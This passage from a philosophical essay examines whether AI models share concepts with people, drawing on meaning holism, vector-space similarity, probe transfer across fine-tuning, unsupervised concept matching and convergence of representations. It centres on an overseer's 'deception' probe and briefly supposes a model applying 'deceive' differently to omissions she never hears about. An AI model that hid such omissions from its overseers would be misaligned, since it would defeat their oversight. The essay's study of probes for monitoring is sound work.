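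Brandom's account can avoid much of this by appealing to the inferences people ought to draw, which change less than the ones they do draw. Some would still change, though. For example, whether one ought to infer from "this is gold" that it is worth less per ounce than platinum depends on the market. But a jump in the price of gold shouldn't make it hard to understand what people said about gold last year.

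### Similar meanings and the regress

The most popular reply is that people don't need the same meanings, only similar ones. If the overseer and the model agree about almost everything to do with deception, their concepts are close enough for her to instruct it and for them to disagree about the rest. This reply works less well when people share few beliefs about the thing a word refers to. Someone who grew up in Omaha has many beliefs about the city, while someone who has never been there may have two or three.

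Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised a deeper difficulty. Suppose the overseer lists what she and the model both believe, beginning with "deceiving someone gives her a false belief". To count this as a shared belief, she has to assume that "false" and "belief" mean the same for both of them. A holist can't assume that. He can say that the two meanings of "false" are similar, but he then has to explain the similarity by further shared beliefs, which contain further words, so he never reaches a belief he can count as simply shared. In *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999), Fodor and Lepore argue against the hope that semantics could rely on similarity of meaning even if nobody can say what sameness of meaning is.

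Fodor and Lepore's opponent, the philosopher Paul Churchland, wanted to measure similarity without counting beliefs. He treated the activity of a group of neurons as a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron, so that two states are similar if their points are close together. *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* (Grindrod, Porter and Hansen, 2024) sets out Fodor and Lepore's objections to this. Any two things are similar in some respect, so Churchland has to say which respects count, and he does so by choosing the dimensions. If the dimensions stand for properties such as blueness and height, he needs a principled reason to treat those properties as basic and the rest as built from them. Fodor and Lepore regard this as a new form of the old problem of separating analytic from synthetic truths. If each dimension stands for a neuron instead, the states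 of two brains with different numbers of neurons lie in different spaces, so the distance between them is undefined.

Churchland responded in 1998 with a mathematical measure of similarity that applies across spaces with different numbers of dimensions. Grindrod and colleagues think the best way to make such comparisons is to look at how the points in each space lie relative to one another and to ignore their coordinates. Suppose a small model has these vectors, each of length one:

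$$\text{deceive} = (1, 0), \qquad \text{lie} = (0.96, 0.28), \qquad \text{refund} = (0, 1).$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their product divided by their lengths, so it is 0.96 for "deceive" and "lie" and 0 for "deceive" and "refund". Now turn the whole space through a right angle:

$$\text{deceive} = (0, 1), \qquad \text{lie} = (-0.28, 0.96), \qquad \text{refund} = (-1, 0).$$

Every vector has changed, but the similarities are still 0.96 and 0. Something like this happens in practice. In *Semantic Holism and Word Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, Musil (2020) points out that word vectors differ each time a model is trained, because training starts from random numbers. Musil concludes that a vector has no significance apart from its position among the others.

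This removes the objection about dimensions, since no dimension has to stand for anything. Whether it stops the regress depends on how points in one space are matched to points in the other. In the example, the words determined the matches. Matching two systems by their relations alone, without such labels, is a separate problem.

### Adding Hemingway to Stein

Grindrod and colleagues used the idea to test how unstable a holistic system is. They distinguish absolute instability, in which a word's point moves, from differential instability, in which its distances to other words change. They argue that only differential instability could threaten communication. They measured both by building simple language models and then training them on more text.

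Their first model used Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which is about 522,000 words long but has only some 5,300 different words. For each word, they counted how often every other word occurred within ten places of it, and these counts made up the word's vector. In the vector for "know", the count for "I" is 1,201 and the count for "to" is 1,095. They then rebuilt the model with Ernest Hemingway's story "A Clean, Well-Lighted Place" added. The story is just under 1,500 words long and lengthened the text by 0.3 percent.

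For the second model they used word2vec, a neural network that learns vectors by predicting a missing word from its neighbours. They trained it on 372,194 Wikipedia articles, about 143 million words, and then on the same articles together with the whole of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which added 21 million words, or 15 percent. The results for four words were:

| Word | Uses in the original text | Uses in the added text | Nearest words before | Nearest words after |
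|---|---|---|---|---|
| know | 1,405 | 3 | understand, it, see | understand, it, see |
| glass | 2 | 5 | chandeliers, prisms, brocade | saucer, waiter, table |
| can | very common | very common | could, must, will | could, must, will |
| atomism | 9 | 662 | hermeneutics, marxian, literalism | hermeneutics, literalism, dialectical |

Every similarity score for "know" changed slightly. Its similarity to "understand", for example, went from 0.95231 to 0.95284. But its nine nearest words stayed the same and in the same order, so "know" was absolutely unstable and differentially stable. The ten nearest words to "can" also stayed the same, except that the last two swapped places. "Glass" changed completely, because Hemingway's story takes place in a café and Stein hardly uses the word.

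Grindrod and colleagues conclude that the instability is harmless. The position of a word that people use often and consistently hardly changes, and as a system takes in more language, even rare words become stable because the words around them have. We should want a theory to detect the changes that remain. Someone who comes to know "glass" mainly from cafés has learned something about the word, and historians of language use the same method to trace how the meaning of "awful" changed from "awe-inspiring" to "terrible".

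A critic could ask how similar two meanings must be for people to understand each other. Grindrod and colleagues answer that understanding may come in degrees. Suppose someone says she likes peas, and her host serves marrowfat peas, which she doesn't like. They understood "peas" slightly differently all along, but the difference only showed at dinner. Grindrod and colleagues add that if there is a threshold, researchers could find it by observing when people complain of being misunderstood. That is reasonable for peas, but less reassuring for someone overseeing an AI model. She and the model may use "deceive" the same way for months and differ only on whether it applies to an omission that she never hears about.

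The study shows that a holistic system can change in one place without changing everywhere, contrary to the strictest form of the objection. It shows less about two speakers who disagree, because the two versions of the first model share nearly all their text. Comparing them is more like comparing one reader before and after a short story than comparing two people with separate lives. In the larger model, some of the movement around "atomism" could be due to chance, since word2vec gives somewhat different results each time it runs on the same text.

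Words can be close in these spaces and still support quite different conclusions, as with "honest" and "dishonest". The similarity of "can" and "must" is 0.89. If the overseer wrote a book arguing that omissions deceive and a colleague wrote one denying it, "deceive" might have much the same neighbours in both books. Comparing lists of neighbours works only because the same spellings appear in both lists. A holist who had to show that "saucer" means the same in both lists would face Fodor and Lepore's regress again.

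There are other reasons not to draw conclusions about current systems. Both models give each word one vector for all its uses, which is partly why the café changed "glass" so much. A transformer can use the surrounding words to distinguish a drinking glass from a pane of glass. Developers also train assistants on much more than which words occur together, and Grindrod and colleagues note that models trained with human feedback depart from the approach they studied. They also built each model from scratch on the larger text, while developers usually continue training the network they have. To learn how much a current model's concepts change when it learns something, researchers have to compare its activations before and after.

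### Probes that outlive the model they were fitted to

Suppose the overseer fits her deception probe and then fine-tunes the model, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In these examples, leaving something out counts as deceiving. She would want to know whether the probe still works and whether it still detects the same concept.

Researchers often need the answer to be yes. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes fitting probes for truth on an unmodified model and using them to measure what later versions believe. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) follows features through training with one fixed sparse autoencoder. If $\bar a_f(t)$ is the average activity of feature $f$ at stage $t$, its drift by the final stage $T$ is

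$$\Delta_f = \bar a_f(T) - \bar a_f(0).$$

A feature could become active on quite different texts and still have a drift of zero if its average stayed the same.

When a probe fails to transfer, the coordinates may have changed while the concepts stayed the same. In the small example above, a probe with weights $(1, 0)$ gives "deceive" a score of 1 and "refund" a score of 0. After the space rotates by 90 degrees, the same probe gives them 0 and −1. All the similarities are intact, and a new probe would work perfectly, but the old probe's boundary is now in the wrong place.

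In practice they seem to move less than that. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted a probe to each of four base models (models that have had only their initial training on text) to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The training prompts came in contrasting types, such as "How can I kill a person?" and "How can I kill a Python process?" Tsatsos then applied the probes, unchanged, to two successors of each model, the developer's chat model and one fine-tuned on reasoning written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

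In the successors, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes performed about as well as before. Their AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one, was between 0.88 and 0.93 on the base models and changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the successors. This is partly because a probe responds only to movement along its own direction, so under simple assumptions a turn of 30 degrees leaves it with $\cos 30° \approx 0.87$ of the separation between the two classes. On the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the probes kept 88 to 98 percent of the separation, more than this calculation predicts.

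Tsatsos also measured directions unrelated to safety, such as the one separating long prompts from short ones. In the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, these turned about as much as the harm direction, so the training probably didn't single out the concept of harm. But on a second set of prompts, the same probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of requests that only sounded harmful, so some of what survived the training was the appearance of harm. Tsatsos also ran no causal tests and didn't examine the models' behavior, so whatever the probes detected could have led to quite new conclusions in the successor models.

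Features from sparse autoencoders seem more fragile. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned a small Gemma 3 model on several tasks and compared its activations before and after. The cosine similarity between the two sets of activations never fell below 0.96, but when Chopra passed them through an autoencoder trained on the original model, the similarity of the resulting features fell as low as 0.557.

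Chopra takes this as a sign of extensive hidden change, but it might also be a small change that the autoencoder magnifies. Suppose a feature's strength is the amount by which an activation's first number exceeds 1, and zero otherwise. If fine-tuning moves the activation from $(1.1, 3)$ to $(0.9, 3.1)$, the feature switches off even though the two vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.998. The high similarity of the raw activations may also be misleading. Tsatsos found that a few very large numbers can dominate such comparisons and hide changes in the rest.

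Larger studies fall in between. Tsatsos describes a 2026 study by Andrey Galichin and colleagues, which found that autoencoders trained on base models reconstruct the activations of chat models 7 to 8 percent worse, and that the features stay relevant but become active in different patterns. Fitting a new autoencoder after fine-tuning wouldn't settle whether a feature had survived. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations with different random starting points, and in one case two autoencoders shared only 30 percent of their features. A "deception" feature could therefore be missing from the new autoencoder even if the model hadn't changed.

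Training can move a model's representations (absolute instability) and can also change the distances among them (differential instability). *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) reports that the directions of features keep shifting during a model's initial training after it is already clear what the features stand for, which looks like a change of coordinates. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) measures both kinds of instability in the representations of particular things. Both increased under ordinary fine-tuning, even for things left out of the training examples, so the representations didn't just move together. Changed distances are better evidence than a rotation that something about the concepts is different, but they don't show which inferences changed.

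### When training changes what a state does

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with their fine-tuned versions on judging whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Whether a probe fitted to one version worked on the other depended on the token it was fitted at. Probes worked almost as well on the other version at the tokens of the text itself, but did much worse in the later layers at the last token, where the model forms its answer. New probes fitted to the fine-tuned models still worked at the last token, but in four of the six families they did worse than the base model's probes had on at least one set of texts. Refitting corrects for a mere change of coordinates, so in those families the distinction itself had become harder to read.

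A second experiment is more relevant to the overseer's question. Laubrock fitted truth probes to statements that a city is in a certain country, then applied them to negated statements, which say that a city is not in a certain country. The measure was $d'$, the distance between the scores of true and false statements divided by their spread. Zero is chance, and a negative value means the false statements score higher.

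In two base models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, the values were −1.28 and −1.43. The direction that looked like "true" apparently tracked whether the city and the country belonged together, regardless of the word "not". After fine-tuning, the probe for simple statements gave +0.69 and +3.05. The models' own answers also improved, from 0.80 to 3.36 in OLMo 2 and from −0.88 to 4.54, the maximum, in Apertus. But even before fine-tuning, probes fitted directly to the negated statements separated true from false perfectly.

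Adding "not" to a statement reverses whether it is true, and this inference is about as good a candidate as any for one that belongs to a concept. A molecularist could reasonably say that a state that ignores negation doesn't carry the concept "true", and that fine-tuning gave the direction in these models a new role. On this view, the models didn't just learn to use a concept they already had, even though the information was there from the start. A probe tested only on simple statements would have missed the change in role.

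Laubrock also copied activations from the fine-tuned models into the base models. In OLMo 2, copying only the activations at the statement's tokens, at layer 12 of 32, produced 82 percent of the improvement. The base model's later layers had never been fine-tuned, so they could already use the copied activations correctly. In Apertus, the same method produced at most 23 percent of the improvement, and most of the change was at the tokens after the statement.

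The overseer could try this with the missing deadline. She would copy the fine-tuned model's activations for the story into the earlier version, which had answered that the customer was not deceived. If the earlier version then answered that the customer was deceived and that someone ought to tell her the truth, it would already have been able to infer what follows from deception before the training. The training would then have changed its belief about omissions and left most of the role of "deceive" as it was.

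## Whether relations alone can match a model's concepts to a person's

Grindrod and colleagues could use words to identify which points to compare, but a model's internal states have no labels. An overseer who wants to find the state that corresponds to her concept "deceive" could fit a probe to examples she has labelled, but then she supplies the match herself. If concepts are defined by their relations to each other, she should also be able to find the match by describing how her own concepts are related, measuring how the model's states are related, and looking for the pairing that makes the two patterns agree.

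### Three concepts and six matchings

Suppose she rates how different "deceive", "lie" and "refund" are from one another. She puts "deceive" and "lie" 2 apart, "deceive" and "refund" 3 apart, and "lie" and "refund" 4 apart. The model has three states, P, Q and R, and nobody knows what they stand for. P and Q are 4 apart, Q and R are 2 apart, and P and R are 3 apart.

There are six ways to pair the concepts with the states. To score each one, we take the difference between each of her distances and the corresponding distance in the model, square it, and add up the results:

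| "deceive" | "lie" | "refund" | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Q | R | 4 + 0 + 4 = 8 |
| P | R | Q | 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 |
| Q | P | R | 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 |
| Q | R | P | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 |
| R | P | Q | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 |
| R | Q | P | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 |

Only the last pairing fits perfectly, so R goes with "deceive", Q with "lie" and P with "refund". This works because the three distances are unequal. "Deceive" is the only concept at distances 2 and 3 from the other two, and R is the only state with those same distances.

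Now suppose that in both systems "refund" is 3 away from both "deceive" and "lie", which are still 2 apart. We can still find the state for "refund", but the other two states fit "deceive" and "lie" equally well in either order, so two matchings are perfect. If all three distances are equal, all six matchings are perfect and the distances can't help us choose between them.

A little outside information can resolve such symmetries. When two distances are equal, learning which state goes with "lie" determines the matching. When all three are equal, one such label leaves two possible matchings, and a second determines which is right. More concepts can also help. If both systems had "promise", and it was closer to "lie" than to "deceive", we could tell those two apart.

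In 2000 Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell proposed comparing neural networks by the distances among their internal states, which works even for networks of different sizes. They still knew which states came from the same input. Two years later, the psychologists Robert Goldstone and Brian Rogosky presented ABSURDIST, an algorithm that translates between two conceptual systems using only the similarities within each. Their simulations showed that these similarities could be enough, and that they worked especially well when combined with some outside information about which concepts correspond. In 2020 Brett Roads and Bradley Love suggested that children might learn words this way. Each concept has a distinctive pattern of relations in what a child sees and a similar pattern in what she hears, so matching the two can get easier as the number of concepts grows.

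### Matching people's colours to a model's

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, tried to match 93 colours between people and language models. There are more than $10^{144}$ ways to pair 93 colours with 93 others, so nobody could score them all. Their method, Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport, replaces each yes-or-no pairing with a weight. Let $D_{ij}$ be how different colours $i$ and $j$ are for people, and $D'_{kl}$ how different colours $k$ and $l$ are for the model. The method looks for weights $\Gamma$ that minimise

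$$\sum_{i,j,k,l} (D_{ij} - D'_{kl})^2 \, \Gamma_{ik} \, \Gamma_{jl}.$$

The weight $\Gamma_{ik}$ is roughly the probability that colour $i$ in one system corresponds to colour $k$ in the other. If every weight were 0 or 1, the sum would be twice the mismatch in the table above, because it counts each pair of concepts in both orders. The search can get stuck on a poor solution, so Kawakita and colleagues ran it 500 times and kept the solution with the smallest sum. They looked at the labels only after that, to count how many colours the method had matched correctly.

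The human ratings came from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness. They rated pairs of colours from 0 (very similar) to 7 (very different), and Kawakita and colleagues averaged the ratings within each group. OpenAI's models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same pairs, with each colour given as a hex code, which is how web pages specify colours. RGB and LAB, two standard systems for describing colours by numbers, served as baselines. The table compares each of these with the people with typical vision:

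| Compared system | Correlation of the ratings or distances | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

Random matching would get 1.08 percent of the colours right, or one in 93. GPT-4's result is striking because knowing only that reds resemble other reds wouldn't be enough to match 85 colours without labels. The correlations alone would not have shown this, since LAB's correlation is nearly as high as GPT-4's.

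However, two systems can score poorly and still have a lot in common. GPT-3.5's mismatches tended to be between similar colours, but the score counts these as complete failures. The method also matched only seven colours between the two groups of people. Yet someone with red-green colour blindness can ask for the red folder, learn that she has picked up the green one, and accept the correction, much as Burge's patient did with "arthritis". On the view that sharing depends on reference, she still has the concept "red".

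Several things also limit what we can conclude from GPT-4's success. The prompt began with a statement that people had described pairs of colours with hex codes, so GPT-4 may have predicted what people would say. The ratings are outputs, and Kawakita and colleagues say it remains unclear whether GPT-4 represents colour internally as we do. They also note that the human participants came from an English-speaking region and that GPT-4 presumably learned mostly from English text, which may have helped the two match.

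### Translating between models without a dictionary

Matching is harder when nobody has comparable ratings and there are thousands of items. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, studied embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole passages of text. Two models usually give the same passage quite unrelated vectors. Jha and colleagues built a translator called vec2vec, which learns to turn one model's vectors into another's without ever seeing two vectors for the same passage. Its training has three main requirements:

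1. A second network should be unable to tell translated vectors from genuine ones.
2. Translating a vector into the other space and back should return the original.
3. The similarities among vectors should survive translation.

Each translator was trained on two sets of a million short passages, with no passage in common. It then translated vectors for new passages from the same dataset, and a translation counted as correct if the nearest of 8,192 genuine vectors belonged to the right passage. Accuracy ranged from 82 to 100 percent across the twenty directions of translation among five text models. Gromov-Wasserstein matching, which had worked for colours, got almost none right when the two models were built on different kinds of network, even though it had the easier task of pairing two sets of vectors for the same passages. The vectors evidently contained enough information for a match,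 but that method couldn't find it.

The translators did less well on unfamiliar material. On medical records, Jha and colleagues found accuracies from 1 to 100 percent. In one of the worst cases, translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 to their targets, but so many wrong vectors were even closer that the target ranked about 1,414th on average among the 8,192 candidates. Translating to and from CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, gave accuracies between 0 and 72 percent.

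These results are about pairs of models, and the method would be hard to apply to an overseer's own concepts. When Jha and colleagues had only 10,000 vectors from one model in a pair, accuracy fell from 92 percent to 1 percent. With 50,000 vectors, it was 81 percent. Nobody has 50,000 comparable measurements of one person's concepts. Researchers could instead use the method to transfer labels from a model they have studied closely to one they haven't, but the labels would be no better than those on the first model.

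### How closely models' similarities follow people's

Researchers can also keep the labels and measure how similar a model's relational structure is to people's. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and had them supply the word. Their main model, LLaMA3-70B, which Meta trained only to predict text, supplied the right word 89 percent of the time after 24 examples. They then compared the similarities among the vectors from which it produced the words with people's judgments.

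On a standard set of word pairs that people had rated for similarity, the model's similarities had a correlation of 0.776 with the ratings, compared with 0.464 for an older kind of word vector. In another test, people looked at pictures of three objects and chose the odd one out. The model's similarities predicted their choice 52.4 percent of the time. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and even a perfect predictor could reach only about 67.7 percent because people's choices vary. The model did worst when people had chosen by colour or texture.

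This is compatible with GPT-4's success at matching colours, because GPT-4 received the colours and instructions to compare them, whereas LLaMA3-70B received descriptions of objects, with no indication that colour would matter. People also saw pictures, which show an object's colour even when its description doesn't mention it.

Xu and colleagues connect their results with conceptual role semantics, which Piantadosi and Hill had already applied to language models. In one experiment, they gave the model an example that paired a description with the wrong label, such as a random string of letters, and then asked about the same description. When this was the only example, the model repeated the wrong label. As they added correct examples of other concepts, it gave the right word more often. Xu and colleagues conclude that the model inferred the concept from its relations to others. They may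 be right, but the other examples might only have shown the model that the task was to name the thing described.

Xu and colleagues argue more broadly that predicting text can lead a model to the right conceptual roles. But their study, like the similarity studies that Piantadosi and Hill cited, doesn't show that the model uses the similarities. They acknowledge that language models don't necessarily draw on these representations when writing ordinary text.

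In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani and colleagues (2025) found that models and people also group items differently at a fine grain. They describe concepts as a compromise between saving space and keeping useful detail. For example, someone who hears about a large brown Labrador barking near a playground may remember only a frightening dog near some children. They call their measures a proxy and don't claim to capture everything about human concepts. But if they are right about the fine-grained differences, it matters for oversight, because an overseer rarely needs help with obvious distinctions and mostly needs the model to tell deception from similar things, such as tact, honest mistakes and harmless omissions.

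### Whether models converge on one representation

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks converge on a common representation of the world as they become more capable. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They expect convergence even if one network learns from images and another from text, because both kinds of data come from the same reality. If the hypothesis is true, and people's concepts have much the same structure, matching a model's concepts to a person's should become easier as models improve.

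*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" and includes evidence about the human brain, but reports no consensus on what the representations converge to. Xu and colleagues also found that language models whose similarities were closer to those of LLaMA3-70B did better on tests of language and reasoning.

Huh and colleagues' best-known evidence comes from 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, a vision model finds the ten most similar pictures. For its caption, a language model finds the ten most similar captions. If $N^A_k(i)$ and $N^B_k(i)$ are the two sets of $k$ neighbours for item $i$, the score is the average share of neighbours that the models have in common:

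$$s = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N^A_k(i) \cap N^B_k(i)|}{k}.$$

A picture contributes 0.3 if three of its ten neighbours agree. Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with larger collections. For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the score fell from 0.135 on the original 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with a collection of 15 million. In a small collection, both models may pick the same neighbour because there is no better match. For a photo of a car, they may both choose the only other car. In a large collection, the vision model may find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so they disagree even though both choices are reasonable.

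When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1 percent of the collection as neighbours instead of the nearest ten, the score stayed stable as the collection grew. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models also still agreed on many of their ten nearest neighbours. More detailed captions improved agreement between vision and language models, but the gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. They also found that newer language models don't follow the original trend when ranked by tests of reasoning and knowledge.

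A separate criticism concerns the size of the models. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that on some measures, models with longer vectors look more alike by chance. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score, so models with more layers have more chances to get a high one. Gröger and colleagues' remedy is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer go with their pictures, and to recompute the best score many times. If $\tau$ is a threshold that the shuffled scores rarely exceed, the corrected score is

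$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\!\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right).$$

For example, the correction turns a score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 into 0.20. It greatly weakened the evidence for convergence from measures that use all the distances. On one of these, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose that models converge on which items are near each other, but not on how far apart they are.

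In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) think the agreement goes beyond close neighbours. They connect all the items in each model with the shortest possible network of links, then check which links the two models share. More capable models shared more links, even after Gröger and colleagues' correction, but the trend flattened as the test required the lengths of the links to agree more closely. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that this test largely repeats the earlier one, because about 88 percent of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour.

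Shi and colleagues also argue that correcting the best score over all layers can remove a trend, so it remains open whether models converge on distances. They think these studies reach different conclusions partly because the studies test for different kinds of agreement. Two models can agree on which items are nearest to each other without agreeing on the distances between them, and can agree on the nearest items among a thousand but not among a million.

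Agreement about neighbours might be enough to match concepts. In the first example, "deceive" is nearest to "lie", while "lie" and "refund" are both nearest to "deceive". Only one of the six matchings preserves this pattern, so we could find it without knowing the distances. But the models would have to agree about nearly every neighbour, and a score of 0.135 means that they share between one and two of ten. Language models agree with each other much more than that, and an overseer can talk to a language model in words they both use, so the comparison with vision models may understate how well she could match its concepts to her own. However, she would need to compare a model with herself, and these results only compare models with each other.

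### From matching distances to shared concepts

If the overseer finds a good match between her concepts and the model's states, the match won't be trivial in the way Newman objected to, because she measured the distances rather than choosing them to fit. But it won't show what the states represent. P, Q and R might respond to talk of refunds, false statements and swindlers, respectively. Texts about swindlers often mention false statements, so these states could be exactly as far apart as "refund", "lie" and "deceive" are for her. Landau and Keren raise the same objection to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that similar structure doesn't settle what a state represents.

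Perhaps the match exists only because the model learned from text that people wrote. This possibility is a serious problem for the claim that every capable system discovers the same reality, because two systems that learned from the same source don't provide independent evidence. It matters less to the overseer, because most people also learned the word "deceive" from other people, and nobody concludes that they don't share the concept. She needs to know whether the match extends to cases that people haven't written about. A model that had only learned which comparisons people make could match her on familiar kinds of deception but differ on new ones. She could test this by asking the model and some colleagues to compare newly invented schemes, and then adding those schemes to the matching.

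A high average can also hide a mistake about the one concept the overseer cares about. GPT-4's 91.4 percent match rate still left eight colours unmatched. The problem is worse with a correlation. There are 4,278 distances among 93 concepts, and swapping "deceive" and "tact" would affect only the 182 between either of them and a third concept, or about 4 percent. If the two were close together, most of those distances would change only slightly. The correlation would hardly fall, but the overseer would have the wrong state for both concepts. She should therefore check the match for "deceive" separately, for example by repeating the matching with different sets of other concepts to see whether "deceive" always matches the same state.

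Matching every distance correctly would still leave out much of what the theory-role account means by a role. The distance between "lie" and "deceive" is the same in both directions, but inferences have a direction. Someone who hears that a seller lied can conclude that he asserted something, but not if they hear only that he deceived a buyer. Two concepts can also be close together and have different uses, as "honest" and "dishonest" do. Different distances don't always mean different use either. Koepke and colleagues cite studies in which networks behaved alike even though their internal representations didn't match.

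Inferences could also help with the matching. When "deceive" and "lie" were equally far from "refund", the distances fitted both ways of pairing the two words with the model's states. If only one of those states leads the model to conclude that somebody asserted something, that state is the better candidate for "lie".

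## What probes and features show about parts

Suppose a linear probe can tell, from a model's activations at the word "cat", that the word names an animal. It is tempting to conclude that the model's representation of "cat" has "animal" as a part. But give four words these vectors:

$$\text{cat} = (1,0,0,0), \quad \text{dog} = (0,1,0,0), \quad \text{horse} = (0,0,1,0), \quad \text{invoice} = (0,0,0,1).$$

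The vectors have nothing in common, yet a probe with weights $(1, 1, 1, 0)$ gives every animal a score of 1 and the invoice a score of 0. Only the probe's weights group the animals together. The weights amount to a list of animals, which came from the labels of whoever fitted the probe.

A probe might also decode "animal" even if it isn't a part of "cat". The probe might be responding to "furry", which often goes with being an animal, but then it would miss goldfish and pick up fur coats. Or the model might represent "cat" in an early layer and infer "animal" from it in a later one, as a person would on hearing that the thing in the garden is a cat.

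A failed probe doesn't show that a part is missing, either. Zhang and McCoy trained a small network to reverse sequences of six numbers, and it got every test sequence right. But when they fitted a linear probe to the vector in which the network stored each sequence, the probe identified the first number only 59 percent of the time.

Stronger evidence would show that the representations of cats, dogs and horses share the same "animal" part. In the example, a probe fitted without the horse could end up with weights $(1, 1, 0, 0)$, and would then fail to classify the horse as an animal. If all three vectors shared a direction for "animal", a probe that had found this direction would classify the horse correctly. Removing "animal" should also leave the rest intact, so that the model could still tell cats from dogs, but it should change what the model does. For example, the model might no longer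 conclude that the cat needs food.

### Eighteen classes of pictures

Lovering and Pavlick made an early systematic attempt to collect all of this evidence. Their pictures of simple shapes varied in layout (horizontal, vertical or ring), shape (rectangles, ovals or polygons) and edges (clean or fuzzy). Each of the 18 combinations had a made-up name and 1,000 training pictures. A "dax", for example, has clean-edged ovals in a horizontal layout.

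Five networks turned the pictures into vectors. Three of them had already learned from large collections of images, and Lovering and Pavlick used these without further training. They trained the other two from scratch on the 18 classes. On top of each network they fitted a linear classifier to name the class and linear probes to detect the layout, shape and edges. They then ran four tests based on Fodor's conditions:

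| Test | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | The classifier names the right class when the layout, shape or edges change and everything else stays the same | About 98% correct |
| Same type | A probe fitted on some classes detects the same part in others | Over 99% on the classes used for fitting, about 75% on new ones in the hardest setting |
| Modularity | After removal of one part, probes no longer detect it but still detect the others | Largely passed: near chance for the removed part, mostly above 75% for the others |
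| Causality | After removal of one part, the classifier can't use it but can still use the others | All five networks failed |

Chance was one in 18 for naming the class, one in three for layout or shape, and one in two for edges. The networks did well on grounding partly because no misleading cue was tied to the classes. In another version, 99 percent of the training pictures of each class had the same colour. When the colours no longer matched the classes, even the networks with earlier training fell to about 75 percent.

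The same-type test comes from an argument by Fodor and Pylyshyn. Given that turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, we can infer that turtles are slower than Ferraris only if "rabbits" is the same concept both times. In the hardest setting, Lovering and Pavlick fitted the layout probe on three classes that all had clean-edged ovals and differed only in layout, then tested it on classes with other shapes or edges. The probe did better when they fitted it on 15 classes and tested it on the other three, presumably because the more varied examples made it easier to isolate what horizontal layouts have in common.

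This is good evidence that the vectors carry something like "horizontal" in a form that doesn't depend much on the shapes. The modularity test also supports this, although in the hardest setting, removing one part sometimes damaged the others. If "horizontal" and "oval" were completely entangled, it would be hard to explain how a network could combine the same "oval" with a ring.

### Why removing a part made no difference

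In the causality test, Lovering and Pavlick removed the layout from the vector and had the classifier name the class. The classifier should then have confused the dax with the "slup", which differs only in layout, but not with the "blick", which has a different shape. However, it still got the layout right far more often than chance.

Their explanation is that the classifier and the probes use different parts of the vector. The network might represent "horizontal" and "oval" separately but also have an unstructured symbol for the combination, and use only that symbol to choose the name. Fodor requires the parts to cause the network's behavior, and in that case they wouldn't.

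But the method of removal could also explain the failure. It fits a linear classifier for a property, flattens the vectors along the directions the classifier uses, and can then repeat the process. The reported results are for a single round. Suppose a network represents a horizontal layout as $(2, 1)$ and a vertical one as $(-2, -1)$, and a probe with weights $(1, 0)$ reads only the first number. Removing the probe's direction leaves

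$$(2, 1) \to (0, 1), \qquad (-2, -1) \to (0, -1).$$

The probe now scores both layouts 0, but some information about the layout remains. A classifier with weights $(1, 1)$, which gave 3 and −3 before, still gives 1 and −1 and gets both right. Because of this remaining information, a network like this would pass the modularity test and fail the causality test even if the layout had an ordinary effect on the classifier.

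More rounds would remove more of the layout, but when Lovering and Pavlick tried this, performance got worse for every property, including those they were trying to keep. The properties may really be entangled, or a method limited to straight lines may be unable to separate them. Lovering and Pavlick say that newer methods might give a different result with the same networks.

The test also can't show whether the three networks with earlier training used "horizontal" for anything in their own tasks. Lovering and Pavlick fitted both the probes and the classifier for these networks themselves, so the test compares two ways of reading a vector, neither of which was part of the original network.

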